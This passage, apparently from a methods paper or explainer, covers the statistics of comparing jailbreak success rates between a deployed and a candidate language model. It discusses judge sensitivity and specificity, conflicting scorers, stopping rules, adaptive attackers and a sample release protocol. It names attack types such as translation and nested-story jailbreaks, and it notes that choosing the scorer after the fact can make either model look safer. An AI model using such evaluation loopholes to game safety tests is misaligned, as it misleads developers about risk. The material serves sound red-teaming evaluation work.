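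But a bound alone cannot support a release, because someone still has to decide whether an effect of that size is acceptable. With 25 and 30 successes in 500 attacks each, the smallest margin the data can support is an odds ratio of 1.92. A developer that adopted it as its threshold would accept a near-doubling of the odds because its sample was small. Ferrara's description of the models as "equivalent to guessing" also depends on a judgement about size, though an easy one, since a detector that beats guessing by 0.15 points is useless for monitoring a model.

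A tight bound also applies only to the quantity measured. One of Ferrara's models gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but its confidence in those answers had an AUROC of 0.647. An evaluator who had preregistered only the yes-or-no answer would have missed this signal.

### Defining the rate

A threshold of 1.5 has no fixed meaning until the developer defines the attack success rate it applies to. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which the evaluator should define through a threat model with three parts:

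- a criterion for what counts as a success
- a distribution of goals, meaning the harmful requests that attackers are likely to make
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and access to the model

The evaluator must also say how single attempts combine into a result for each goal.

Comparing two rates requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail this requirement, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that the observed rates measure those probabilities.

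Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of 160 "harmful" prompts from a large published comparison of attacks. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids. The original study concluded that attacks often got models to violate OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category and found that one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

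Harmless prompts also make the measured difference between models smaller. Suppose that 20% of the prompts are harmless and both models answer all of them. On the remaining prompts, attacks succeed 5% of the time against the deployed model and 10% against the candidate, an odds ratio of 2.11. The measured success rates are then 24% and 28%, and the odds ratio is only 1.23. The candidate would fall below a threshold of 1.5 even though it doubles the real success rate.

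### How judge errors change the odds ratio

A judge can flag a failed attack as a success or miss a real one. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of failures that it correctly leaves unflagged. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result:

judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose attacks truly succeed 1% of the time on the deployed model and 2% of the time on the candidate, an odds ratio of 2.02, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. In 10,000 attacks on the deployed model, the judge flags 90 of the 100 real successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures, for a judged rate of 2.9%. In 10,000 attacks on the candidate, it flags 180 of the 200 real successes and 196 of the 9,800 failures, for a judged rate of 3.8%. The measured odds ratio is 1.32, below a threshold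 of 1.5. With 25,000 attacks per model, the candidate would pass a non-inferiority test about four times out of five, even though its true odds ratio is above the threshold. Larger samples would make this mistake more likely.

When attacks rarely succeed, specificity matters far more than sensitivity:

| Specificity (sensitivity 90%) | Judged rate, deployed | Judged rate, candidate | Measured odds ratio |
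|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.02 |
| 99.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 1.66 |
| 99% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 1.48 |
| 98% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 1.32 |
| 95% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 1.16 |

Lowering the judge's sensitivity to 60%, with perfect specificity, would leave the odds ratio at 2.01 if the judge misses the same share of successes on both models.

Solving the formula for the true rate corrects the error if the developer knows the judge's error rates precisely, but a small mistake in those rates has a large effect. With judged rates of 2.88% and 3.76%, the corrected odds ratio is 2.02 if the specificity is 98%, but 1.65 if it is 98.5% and 3.35 if it is 97.5%. Estimating the specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 failed attacks with reliable human labels. Having people check only the responses that the judge flags requires less labeling. With 5,000 attacks per model, they would check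 about 330 responses in total, and removing the false alarms would restore an odds ratio of about 2.

Allowing repeated attempts makes false alarms more common. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of ten safe responses to the same request 18% of the time. The developer therefore has to measure error rates for the whole procedure, including the retries.

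A judge may also make different errors on different models. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Its expected success rates are nevertheless 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because it makes more false alarms on the first and misses more successes on the second. These rates give an odds ratio of 1.76 between two equally vulnerable systems, and reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide the problem. They also cite two judges that often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response but rarely made this mistake with other models.

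### Different scorers and repeated verdicts

Nguyen and colleagues scored a translation attack on 150 cases. Matching refusal phrases gave 144 successes, and a language model gave 4. A third scorer, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave 94. No scorer was consistently the strictest. For an attack that hides the request in a nested science-fiction story, the classifier counted no successes and the language model counted 56.

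The choice of scorer can also reverse a comparison between models. For an attack that evolves its prompts through random variation and selection, the language model judged 32 of 50 attempts successful against Vicuna and 23 of 50 against Qwen3, an odds ratio of 2.1. The classifier counted 2 successes against Vicuna and 8 against Qwen3, an odds ratio of 0.22. These estimates are rough, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that their differences are statistically significant. Still, a developer who could choose the scorer after the experiment could make either model look safer.

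Even a single judge may change its verdict when asked again. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned a verdict of "harmful" several times in a row. Requiring ten of these verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For one attack the rate fell from 96% to 80%, so the odds of success were six times as high when one verdict was enough. At temperature 0, where the judge's verdicts do not vary, the number required made no difference.

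Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success, but requiring several verdicts to agree also lowers the measured rate by discarding real successes. A judge that recognizes a harmful response 98% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 82% of the time. Temperature 0 makes the verdicts repeatable but not more accurate. The study mentions an evaluation set of only 10 prompts, and its introduction says that a higher judge temperature inflates success rates by up to 54 points, whereas the results show a fall of that size. The rankings of the attacks did not change with the number of verdicts, but a release threshold also depends on the actual rates. The developer should therefore register the judge's version, prompt and temperature, and the number of verdicts required.

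### When to stop testing

A developer that watches the results come in may be tempted to stop as soon as the p-value is below 0.05. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, one comparison looked significant after 9 cases, but the effect disappeared in the planned sample of 20. Each look at the data gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, recommend group sequential testing, in which the evaluator plans the number of looks and uses a stricter limit at each. Under Pocock's version the limit is the same every time:

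| Equally spaced looks | False alarms if every look uses p < 0.05 | Limit that keeps false alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |

Non-inferiority tests have the same problem. A candidate whose true odds ratio equals the threshold should pass 5% of the time, but with five uncorrected looks it would pass about 13%.

Several stopping rules can be used at the planned looks. Arviv and colleagues suggest stopping when the difference is clearly within a predefined equivalence margin, or when a meaningful difference has become unlikely. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping when a model's 95% interval had narrowed to ±2.5 points saved 80% of the cost. Their method assumes independent observations, so its error guarantee would not hold for repeated attempts at the same prompts unless the analysis accounted for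 them.

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop tool addresses the different question of when to stop sampling. It stops when the Bayesian interval for a model's score is narrow enough, or when more data is barely narrowing it any further (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). In nine validation settings, it cut the planned trials by 57% to 97%, and the scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. The institute's *Optimal stopping* advises running the tasks in random order so that the early ones do not bias the estimate.

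The precision target matters a lot when attacks rarely succeed. Pilditch used an interval 5 percentage points wide in the validation. At a success rate of 5%, optstop's default 97% interval reaches that width after about 360 independent attacks. Showing non-inferiority at an odds ratio of 1.5 takes about 1,580 attacks per model, which corresponds to a width of about 2.4 points. The tool requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%, but a model with a 5% rate would not trigger this safeguard. A developer can use optstop to avoid wasting trials but still needs a separate test to compare the models.

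### Attackers who adapt

Sending both models the same fixed prompts makes the comparison easy to analyse, but it measures only resistance to those prompts, whereas real attackers change their approach when a request fails. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target itself, from transfer attacks, developed on another model. If testers developed their prompts on the deployed model, the experiment compares direct attacks on that model with transfer attacks on the candidate.

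The comparison is fairer if the developer fixes the attack procedure instead of the prompts. Each model faces attackers with the same goals, tools, time and number of attempts. The unit of analysis is the goal, because later attempts at a goal depend on earlier ones. Human testers learn as they work. If they all attack the deployed model first, the candidate will face more experienced attackers, so the developer should randomize the order of the models or use a separate team for each.

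Adaptive testers may not want to fix the number of attacks either. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proposes tests that remain valid when the auditor decides during the audit which case to test next and when to stop. The auditor starts with one notional dollar and bets against the null hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

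Suppose the null hypothesis is that at most 2% of attacks succeed against the candidate, whatever the auditor tries. The auditor can bet so that each success multiplies the money by 2.5 and each failure multiplies it by 0.969. Seven successes in the first 100 attacks would turn $1 into about $33, enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. A conventional test planned for exactly 100 attacks would need only six successes. The betting test needs one more because it lets the auditor stop at any time. Such a test can show that a weakness exists, but an auditor who concentrates on weak spots learns little about the average success rate, which is what an odds ratio compares.

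### An example protocol

The following protocol applies these choices to a release worth $1 million a year. Its figures are invented for illustration.

| Item | What the developer registers |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to replace the deployed model with the candidate |
| Attack set | 1,600 requests in each of two categories, phishing messages and fake invoices. The testers write them without access to either model, and both models receive every request |
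| Attempt budget | One try per request, because the service suspends an account after one refused fraud request |
| Judge | A language model with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity on each model. People who do not know which model wrote a response check every flagged one |
| Baseline | 5% in each category, estimated from records of real use |
| Threshold | An odds ratio of 1.43, which is a rise from 5% to 7%. With 50,000 requests a year in each category and a loss of $500 per success, the extra losses would then equal the benefit |
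| Pooled or per category | The overall odds ratio within each category; both categories must pass |
| Test | A one-sided non-inferiority test for paired results, with a 5% error rate |
| Sample size | 1,600 requests per category, for about 90% power in each if the models are equally vulnerable and their outcomes differ on 5% of requests, as in a pilot |
| Stopping rule | Two looks, after 800 and 1,600 requests. A category passes if z is below −1.875 at either look, instead of the usual −1.645 |
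| Multiple comparisons | No correction for the release decision, because both categories must pass. All other comparisons are exploratory |
| If both categories pass | Release the candidate |
| If z is above 1.875 in either category | Hold the candidate back and retrain it |
| Any other final result | Keep the deployed model. A further evaluation needs new requests and a new registration, and its report must include this result |

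The second look at the data raises the required sample by about 11%, but the developer then has a good chance of finishing a category halfway through its sample. Each category needs 90% power so that an equally safe candidate has about an 81% chance of passing both. With 80% power in each, that chance would be only 64%.

Suppose after 800 phishing requests, human checkers have confirmed 36 successes against the deployed model and 32 against the candidate. Of these requests, 18 succeeded against both models, so z is −2.76 and the category passes. For fake invoices, the counts are 35 and 41, with 21 requests succeeding against both, so z is −1.19 and testing continues. After 1,600 fake-invoice requests, the counts are 72 and 81, with 42 succeeding against both. The odds ratio is 1.13 and z is −2.05, so this category also passes and the developer releases the candidate. If the developer had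 registered a loss of $710 per success instead of $500, the threshold would have been 1.3, z for fake invoices would have been −1.21, and the deployed model would have stayed in use.
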